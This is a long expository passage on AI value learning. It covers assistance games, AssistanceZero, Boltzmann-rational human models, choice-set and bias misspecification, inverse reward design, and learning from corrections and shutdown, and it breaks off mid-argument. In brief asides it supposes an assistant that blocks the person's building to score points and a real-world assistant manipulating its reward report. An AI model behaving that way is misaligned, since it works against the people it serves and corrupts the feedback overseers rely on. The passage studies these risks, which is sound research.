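Dewey's and Hibbard's agents treat the person as a part of the world that provides evidence. But someone who wants help with a job usually explains it, shows the helper where things are kept, and corrects mistakes, rather than just working while the helper watches. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, to give the person a reason to do these things and the machine a reason to learn from them.

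Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. A robot could adopt the inferred function as its own, but this plan has two faults. First, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. The designer can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that watching a person make coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot too little. It never learns where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

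### The game and its order of play

The game has two players, a person H and a robot R, and the designer specifies:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ
- r(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward when the players take actions a^H and a^R in state s and the person's objective is θ
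- P₀, the joint probability of each starting state and each θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a state and a θ sampled from P₀. Only the person learns θ, but both the person and the robot know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action. They receive the same reward and see each other's action, and the next state is sampled from T. The best pair of policies, one for each player, maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

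The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on the rewards. If the robot could see its rewards, it could often work out θ from them while ignoring the person.

The person teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises their shared payoff, although no rule of the game requires it. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have goals of their own, whereas this robot falls short only because it lacks information. The game also assumes that the problems of the previous section are solved, so both players see the same states, the reward function applies directly to those states, and the person knows θ. The game includes only one person, so the designer doesn't have to decide how to combine several people's objectives.

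### What the robot has to remember

Cooperative games in which the players see different things are generally very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which describes the person's objective and is known only to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule for choosing an action based on θ.

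The coordinator therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard problem of a single agent that cannot see the full state of its world. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 100 if there are 20 world states and 5 possible objectives. It follows that in at least one optimal pair of policies, the robot's actions depend only on the current world state and its posterior over θ, while the person's actions depend on those and on θ itself, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at its posterior.

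The problem can still be hard. If the person has 3 possible actions and there are 5 objectives, the coordinator has 3⁵ = 243 rules to choose from at each step, and has to pair each one with every robot action.

Another result applies to a robot that first learns from a person and then works alone. Once alone, it gets no more evidence about θ, like the agent with the sealed box, so it should maximize the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by its posterior. If reward is linear in θ, as in the example below, the robot can act as if θ were equal to its posterior mean. This shortcut would be a mistake while the robot can still learn by asking, as the cleaning robot could.

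### Paperclips and staples

A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the person acts as an expert would, making whatever is worth most on their own turn. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It expects a value of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 from making 90 staples and 50 from making 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples.

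Suppose θ is 0.49. The expert's two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 of reward on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

The same arithmetic shows when the person benefits from teaching the robot. For θ below 0.5, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is also better for θ above 0.5 until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot's best replies don't change if it learns that the person behaves this way, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

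Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach. The theorem shows only that teaching this way helps in some games. In this game, a person with θ drawn from the uniform prior would teach about 11% of the time, and the average total would rise only from 69 to about 69.3. Most of the benefit comes from cases where the robot would otherwise misjudge a nearly indifferent person.

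### Teaching a robot to find its way around

The navigation experiment tested teaching on a larger problem. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot observes. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the grid and fading with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the person knows the weights, θ.

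The experimenters simulated the person as well as the robot. The expert version took the path with the highest reward. The teaching version used this rule:

path = the path τ that maximizes θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and θ·φ(τ) is the path's reward. φ_θ is the set of totals the robot would expect from someone with objective θ, so the second term penalizes a path that would mislead the robot about θ. The constant η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for clarity. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. The teacher visited both good areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the whole grid was much more accurate.

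The experimenters ran both versions on the same 500 randomly chosen settings of θ. The robot did better after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, whether there were 3 features or 10. It had lower regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred θ instead of the true one, and its inference was closer to the truth on two measures.

The robot assumed that the person would act as a more or less reliable expert, and the teacher did better by violating that assumption. The results also depended on how reliable the robot assumed the person to be. If it assumed that people move at random, it learned nothing from any path. If it assumed near-perfect choices, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the teacher could not distinguish between them. Regret was lowest between these extremes. These results are good for a teacher who knows exactly how the robot learns, but the experiment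 did not test whether ordinary users know this or could act on it.

### What the designer still supplies

As with the value learner, the designer has to supply the candidate objectives Θ, the prior (part of P₀) and the likelihood, which here is an assumption about the person's policy. A robot that sees the person make two staples estimates θ at 0.25 if it assumes the person is an expert, at about 0.22 if it assumes the person is the teacher described above, and at 1/6 if it assumes the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

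The game's solution includes a policy for the person, but this assumption is still needed because real people may not follow that policy. Suppose that, by an odd convention, the person makes two of whichever item they want less, and the robot knows to produce the other one. If θ is 0.9, the person makes two staples, worth 0.2, and the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 81. The total is almost as good as the 82.8 from the ordinary convention, and neither player could do better by changing alone. But if the person follows the ordinary convention while the robot follows the odd one, the person makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth only 9.

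The best pair of policies is the one the players would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

People may also not know θ, though the game assumes they do. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what they like. In a bandit problem, a person chooses repeatedly among options and learns how good each one is only by trying it. In simulations with several kinds of learner, a robot with the correct model of how the person learns reduced the person's regret. A robot that assumed the person already knew what they wanted and only made occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than if they had no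 help.

### Learning the objective while helping

Designers usually fix a human model and look for the robot's best response to it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues showed that once the person's policy is fixed, finding this best response is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. They also argued that an assistant designed this way can satisfy people's preferences better than a system that first learns a reward function and then maximizes it.

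Suppose a robot is making dinner for someone who gets home at six, and it doesn't know whether they want the food spicy. A robot that must choose a reward function before it starts has to either guess or wait until six. A robot in an assistance game can chop the onions, which it needs either way, and ask about the chilli when the person arrives. Cooking and asking are both actions in the same POMDP, so the robot can plan around an answer it doesn't have yet.

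This flexibility requires a more demanding model of the person. A system that learns a reward function from ratings needs an assumption about how people rate things, while an assistant has to predict how a person will respond to whatever it does throughout the task. Assistance games also require much more computation, and for years researchers solved only small ones, with at most about ten possible objectives, such as collecting lemons.

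### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a much larger game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint (θ) that only they can see, and an assistant tries to help. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10 and there are ten types of block (counting air), which allows about 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

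The first assistant was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but this changes the game, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

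AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends the chess program AlphaZero. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations before it acts. The network learns from simulated games in which the training program has access to the blueprint. The training houses therefore act as the prior, and the simulated builder supplies the likelihood.

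Eight human models were candidates for the simulated builder. Five people were recorded in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of the sessions. Two of the models had learned only to maximize reward, one of them as an approximation of Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted people's actions badly and built far too quickly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing about 40% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The model chosen was piKL, which plans ahead for reward but favours moves to which the imitation model assigns high probability. It finished 75% in ten minutes and predicted people's actions nearly as well as the best imitation model.

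With this simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the builder needed 179 actions instead of 245. Another assistant, trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate recordings of the human assistant, built about 3%.

Sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and an expert human assistant 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

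This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable and that a human model based on very little data can be useful with strangers. But the task fits the game's assumptions unusually well, because every participant saw the goal on the screen and the program could score every block. The study also did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues thought RLHF would be too hard to apply here because it is unclear how a person would judge a single action, such as one step to the left.

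One proposal is to train a language model through an assistance game. Developers would write a large set of task descriptions to serve as θ. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would still give it a low score. This moves the designer's assumptions into the task descriptions, the simulated user and the judge. If real users mean something different by the same words, the assistant will learn the simulated user's meaning.

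### Learning from repeated rounds

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) look for mathematical guarantees in a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. Preferences can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins.

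Even this game has 5¹⁵ pairs of policies to search, or about 30 billion, when there are 10 possible preferences and each player has 5 actions. The search can be limited to the assistant's policy, which is a table with one response for each of the person's actions, because the person can choose whichever entry suits their current preference. Each further entry adds less value as the table fills up, and efficient algorithms for problems with this property guarantee about 63% of the best possible value (1 − 1/e). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

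Their main algorithms approach this 63% benchmark as the rounds go on. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2), or 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds.

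The person in this model runs a prescribed algorithm. In each round, they compute what a central planner would have recommended given all of their past preferences, then play the human part of that recommendation. The algorithm is designed to change its recommendations rarely, so the assistant has time to adapt. Few people would follow this algorithm, and the faster rate also requires them to memorize a code.

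The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the original game does not allow. It therefore doesn't need a list of candidate objectives or a prior, but somebody has to build a channel that reports how well each round went for the person. Dewey's concern about reward maximizers applies here too, because a real-world assistant might find a way to influence the report. The guarantee also doesn't cover preferences that change in response to earlier rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning in that case has fundamental limits.

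### Agreeing on a meaning in one round

People can often communicate without first agreeing on a code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give conditions under which a person and a robot can do this with a single action. In their example, the two have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

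Consider first a robot that assumes the person chooses as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they go to the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side:

P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds the block at the side. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, and the same is true for any b below 1/3.

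If the person anticipates how this robot will respond and knows that it sometimes makes mistakes, someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because that leaves the robot in less doubt and makes a mistake less likely. Someone who wants the wide shape still does better to start at the side. A robot that expects the person to reason this way can take a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. It then completes the right shape however small b was, as long as the person chooses reliably enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the person's behaviour pedagogic and the robot's pragmatic. They call the robot corrigible because the person can always redirect it to either goal, which is a narrower property than accepting being shut down.

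This single round of reasoning provably gives a best pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses no reward by signalling. The block game qualifies because someone who wants the tall shape needs a block on top anyway. The paperclips-and-staples game does not qualify, because it has infinitely many values of θ and only three actions, and a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 of reward to teach the machine. The method also checks every goal in turn, which is quick for two shapes but impossible for the 10^400 possible houses in Minecraft.

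The human model assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and expects to be understood, and the proof takes the limit in which the person always chooses the best action. The example had no human participants, and earlier researchers had warned that a robot may make mistakes if it treats someone as a teacher when they are not teaching. The two players can do without an agreed code only because they start with the same expectation of how a person would build alone, which the designer has to give the robot.

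## Choosing a model of how human behaviour reflects human goals

Each of these designs needs a likelihood for what people do. The tea-and-coffee robot used 0.8 and 0.2, which its designer simply made up. Nobody could do that for every action a person might take, so most researchers use a formula that works out the probabilities from the value of each option:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(b; θ))

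In this formula for Boltzmann rationality, Q(a; θ) is the value under θ of taking action a and then acting well, and the sum runs over every option b open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are uniformly random when β is 0 and approach perfection as β goes to infinity (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

With the drinks worth 1 and 0 as before, a tea-lover at β = 1 takes tea with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and a coffee-lover takes it with probability 0.27. From an even prior, one cup of tea therefore gives a posterior of 0.73 that the person prefers tea. At β = 5 the same cup gives 0.99. (The original likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a β of about 1.39.)

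Each cup of tea multiplies the robot's odds that the person prefers tea by exp(β), and each cup of coffee divides them by the same factor. If a tea-lover makes random mistakes and chooses tea on only 73% of mornings, tea will lead by about 46 cups after 100 mornings, and the robot will be practically certain that the person prefers tea. It would reach the same conclusion more slowly if the person chose tea on only 55% of mornings.

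Now suppose that a tea-lover takes coffee seven mornings in ten out of habit, because the coffee machine is next to the door. After ten mornings the person has chosen coffee four more times than tea. At β = 1 the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the robot judges the person a coffee-lover with probability 0.98. Further mornings make the robot more certain of this wrong conclusion, because the habit is a systematic error and doesn't average out as random errors do.

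### Where the formula comes from

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann formula to Luce's choice axiom, from mathematical psychology. The axiom implies that each option has a positive desirability v, and that people choose an option with probability equal to its v divided by the sum of v over all the options. The odds of choosing tea over coffee therefore stay the same whatever other drinks are available. Setting v = exp(β × Q) gives the Boltzmann formula.

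Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person never makes mistakes. In a random-utility model, each option has a value that the observer knows about plus a random amount the observer can't see, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. Daniel McFadden proved a converse in 1974, showing that if the choice probabilities follow this formula, the random amounts must have a Gumbel distribution.

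These two readings give the same probabilities but call for different responses from a robot. If a tea-lover takes coffee by mistake, the robot could reasonably offer to swap the cup. If they slept badly and want coffee today, the robot should leave the coffee alone.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the formula from the principle of maximum entropy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they modelled the routes that drivers take. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the observed trips, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution that required the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. Under that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a similar derivation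 for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the formula into Bayes' rule to get a posterior over reward functions. They did this because typical behaviour fits many reward functions, so an algorithm that returns only one hides the uncertainty. Cognitive scientists use the same calculation, which they call inverse planning, to describe how people infer each other's goals. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake.

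These derivations show that the formula follows from a few simple assumptions, some of them more about the observer's ignorance than the person's psychology. None of them shows that people actually behave this way. Ramachandran and Amir say only that their version fits their assumptions and is "easy to reason with."

### Setting β

The simplest option is to fix β in advance. Ramachandran and Amir do this, though they note that, strictly speaking, the robot should be uncertain about β too. A designer can also fit β to records of people whose goals are known, or have the robot infer it for each person along with θ.

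A robot can infer β from a person's choices because people with different values of β choose differently. Suppose a person who prefers tea takes it on seven mornings out of ten, and the robot initially considers β = 1 and β = 5 equally likely. Someone with β = 5 would almost never take the wrong drink three times in ten, so the robot should now consider β = 1 more than 7,000 times as likely as β = 5.

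But choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. A person with β = 2 who values the preferred drink at 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who values it at 2. The designer therefore has to fix either β or the scale of the values before the data can determine the other. A better β also doesn't help with the habitual coffee drinker. The β that best fits seven coffees and three teas is about 0.85, which still gives a probability of 0.97 that the person prefers coffee.

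Some noise in a person's choices helps the robot infer how strong their preferences are. A person with infinite β always takes the drink they prefer, so their choices never show whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. At the same known, finite β, a person who takes tea 73% of the time has a weaker preference for it than one who takes it 99% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a Boltzmann-rational person reveals far more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. The robot can use this information only if the β it assumes is about right.

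### What the person was choosing between

The sum in the formula runs over the person's options, which the robot often has to guess. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. The shopper doesn't notice a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

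The same thing can happen at breakfast if the coffee has fallen behind the flour. The person will take tea whether or not they prefer it, so their choice should leave the robot's belief that they prefer tea at 0.5. With β = 1, a robot that assumes they saw both drinks will be 0.73 sure that they prefer tea after one morning, and 0.99 sure after five.

In the worst cases, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a guest can find only tap water and sour milk, and drinks the water, but the robot thinks the guest chose from coffee, tea and tap water. If the guest likes tap water least of those three, the robot mistakes the worst of them for the best. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, errors of this kind did the most harm. The assumed and real sets of options overlapped, but each had something the other lacked, and only the robot's assumed set included the best option.

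The mistake can also be subtle. In another simulation, a person showed a robot how to cross a grid that contained lava and a goal square. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since that is what "goal" usually means. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This was enough to make the robot infer a badly wrong reward.

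Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors do no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first, the gains and losses cancel. This doesn't help if the robot always makes the same error. An error is easiest to catch when the person chooses something the robot had treated as impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default.

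### Duplicate options and whole routes

The formula can also go wrong when the list of options is correct, because Luce's axiom treats every option as separate, however similar some of them are. The usual example, credited to McFadden in the lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2*, is a commuter who is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus, we would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses, but the axiom gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

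Three tins of the same tea beside one tin of coffee have the same effect. At β = 1, the formula has a coffee-lover taking tea with probability 3/(3 + e) = 0.52, simply because there are more tins of it. Bobu and colleagues point out that this problem is built into robotics, where the options are usually paths through space and almost every path has countless near-copies. Their model, LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how much company it has:

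P(a | θ) ∝ exp(R(a; θ)) / Σ_b s(a, b)

Here R(a; θ) is the reward of path a (with β absorbed into it), and s(a, b) is the similarity of paths a and b, which is highest when they have the same features. If the three tins count as identical, the model divides each tin's weight by three, and the coffee-lover's chance of taking tea falls back to 0.27.

Bobu and colleagues compared the Boltzmann formula with LESS in 2020 by asking 77 people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same two paths plus two more good ones on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann formula but weaker evidence for LESS, because the second group had only 37 people, probably too few to reveal a modest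 error. With LESS, the designer must also choose which features make paths similar and how quickly similarity fades with distance.

A related choice is whether to model the person as picking a whole route or one turn at a time. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good roads from A to B, two of which begin with the same stretch. If the driver picks a whole route, each has a probability of 1/3. If the driver picks at each junction, the separate road has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. They count this against the turn-by-turn model, because routes with equal rewards get unequal probabilities. That model's probabilities also change for the drive back from B to A.

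Their own test used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the whole-route model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the turn-by-turn model and 72.4% for a rule based on expected travel time. The advantage over the turn-by-turn model is real but small. The two-bus example also makes the 50/25/25 split look more reasonable than it did in 2008. If the two roads that share a first stretch are nearly the same road, a driver may well treat them as one option. The turn-by-turn model gets this right only when those two roads happen to separate after the third has branched off.

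### Noise that lasts

Both versions treat each new trip as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person takes A four days running. Most people would then expect A on the fifth day, but a robot that knows the reward function and uses the ordinary formula still expects B, because the earlier trips don't affect its prediction.

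Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the formula to policies:

P(π | θ) ∝ exp(β × J(π; θ))

J(π; θ) is the expected total reward from following policy π. The person in effect draws a policy once and keeps to it, so past actions help to predict later ones.

This changes what the robot should infer about the tea-lover with a coffee habit. Suppose that a policy can be any fixed daily probability of taking tea, and that J is the average value of the drink per morning. With β = 1, seven coffees and three teas now give a probability of only 0.58 that the person prefers coffee. If the pattern continues for years, the robot becomes certain that the person usually takes coffee, but the probability that they prefer it never rises above about 0.60, because the robot treats the habit as a single piece of evidence.

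The robot is equally cautious about a tea-lover who takes tea every day, and its confidence that this person prefers tea never exceeds 0.73. The designer could raise β to 10, but the robot's belief that the habitual coffee drinker prefers coffee would then climb towards 0.98 again over successive mornings. In this model β describes how closely people's lasting habits follow their values, and the robot can't learn this by watching one person's habit for longer.

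Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The model predicted people's moves far better than the ordinary formula did, and about as well as a model trained by imitation on much more data. They hoped that better predictions would also lead to better inference of unknown rewards. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because the reward in the game was known.

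Imitation is the main alternative to such formulas. A designer can also combine the two, as in AssistanceZero's simulated builder. Laidlaw and Dragan note that imitation needs a lot of data and may not carry over to a new setting. A language model that plays the user in an assistance game is also a model of human behaviour, learned mostly from text, so a designer who uses one assumes that real users behave as it does.

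### Biases and false beliefs

A designer who knows what kind of mistake people make can include it in the likelihood. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation, using hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is about 3.4 and 100/31 is about 3.2. On day 30 the choice becomes $100 today or $110 tomorrow, so they switch to the $100.

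In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop, and eats there instead. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Her route makes sense if she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

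The model infers preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of random noise together, by considering many combinations of them. In another example, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and a higher one if the designer thought a large amount of random noise unlikely. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and explained the visit to the café as random noise.

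Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Most of them favoured explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. The model's inferences are therefore much like people's, but the study can't show whether those inferences are correct, because the diners were invented and had no real preferences to check them against.

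The same calculation can account for false beliefs. The robot assigns a probability to each belief the person might hold and works out what they would do if they held it. If Beth's long route leads past a noodle shop that has closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The designer has to decide which beliefs are possible and how likely each one is.

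Chan and colleagues offer a more general way to write down biases. They begin with the Bellman equation, the standard rule for the value of being in state s when a person plans perfectly:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The person takes the action a with the highest expected sum of immediate reward r and discounted later value γV(s′), where P gives the probability of each next state s′. Each bias changes one part of this calculation. Lowering γ makes the person short-sighted, inflating the probabilities of good outcomes makes them optimistic, and weighting losses more than gains makes them loss-averse. Replacing the maximum with a softmax gives Boltzmann rationality.

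A known bias can even make people's goals easier to infer. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving examples, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not they like to go fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays in lane. But this only helps if the robot knows the driver is short-sighted, and Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

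People also change as they gain experience. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person being observed was not exploring and did not change policy over time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, where the person starts out acting badly and improves. They consider two kinds of learner. One approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy over time, and the other is "no-regret", which usually means that their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring such a learner's reward, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A robot that uses these methods still has to assume something about how people learn.

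### Commands, corrections and stated reward functions

People also tell machines what to do, push them out of the way and switch them off. Jeon and colleagues showed in 2020 that one formula can model nearly all of this behaviour. The designer specifies the options the person had and a grounding function that maps each option to robot behaviour. The robot then assumes that the person chose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the reward of the corresponding behaviour). When the person compares two robot behaviours, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to train language models.

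A person who can switch the robot off chooses between letting it continue with its plan and making it stay where it is from then on. If they press the switch, the robot should conclude that its plan was probably worse than doing nothing, and avoid similar plans in future. A person who pushes the robot's arm chooses from all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding function maps each push to a smoothly adjusted path.

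A robot can also learn from the commands a person could have given but didn't. Suppose someone tells a robot beside a pond, "Do not go into the water." The robot considers two possible goals: the person wants it to fetch a ball by the dry path, or wants it to stand still. Both actions obey the command. If the grounding function counts them as equally likely, the command is worth 0.5 under either goal, so its value alone does not distinguish them. The person could instead have said "Stand still", which is worth 1 if they want the robot to stand still and 0 if they want the ball. At β = 5, someone who wants the ball gives the water command with probability 0.92, and someone who wants the robot to stand still gives it with probability 0.08. With an even prior, the robot should be 92% sure that it is meant to fetch the ball.

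Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about the true objective, not as the objective itself. The robot assumes only that the designer probably picked a reward function that led to good behaviour in the settings they had in mind.

Suppose a designer gives a robot one point for each cup it delivers and tests it in a kitchen with a tiled floor. The rule works equally well there whether or not the owner minds spills on carpet, so the designer would have been equally likely to write it in either case. The robot therefore learns nothing from the rule about whether the owner minds such spills. In a house with carpets, it has a reason to carry the cup carefully or take another route, because the owner may mind. If it treated the rule as its objective, it would have no reason to care about the carpet.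 The robot can take such precautions only if the objectives it considers include one in which carpets matter and it knows that the tests took place on tiles.

People tend to praise or criticize performance relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat criticism as a sign that the behaviour the person expected was better than what the robot did, rather than treating praise and criticism as points for the robot to collect. The robot then has to estimate that expected behaviour, which it may never have seen.

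Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes that, once θ is fixed, errors in different kinds of evidence are independent. If an owner wrongly believes that a carpet is waterproof, the same mistake may affect their instructions, their corrections and the reward function they write, and the robot will count it three times.

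The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence about their goals. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm probably thought a nudge would not be enough. But they may never have been told that nudging works, in which case the robot is wrong to assume they knew they had that option.

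## Why behaviour alone cannot supply that model

Every human model in the previous section rested on the designer's assumptions about how people act. Learning the model from the same behaviour that the machine uses to learn what people want would be safer, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible, however much behaviour the machine observes.

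They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's habits, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, which covers what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The machine can observe only π, and any reward function at all fits it. To see this, pick any R and pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so further observation would tell it nothing new. The likelihood of the policy under a given reward is

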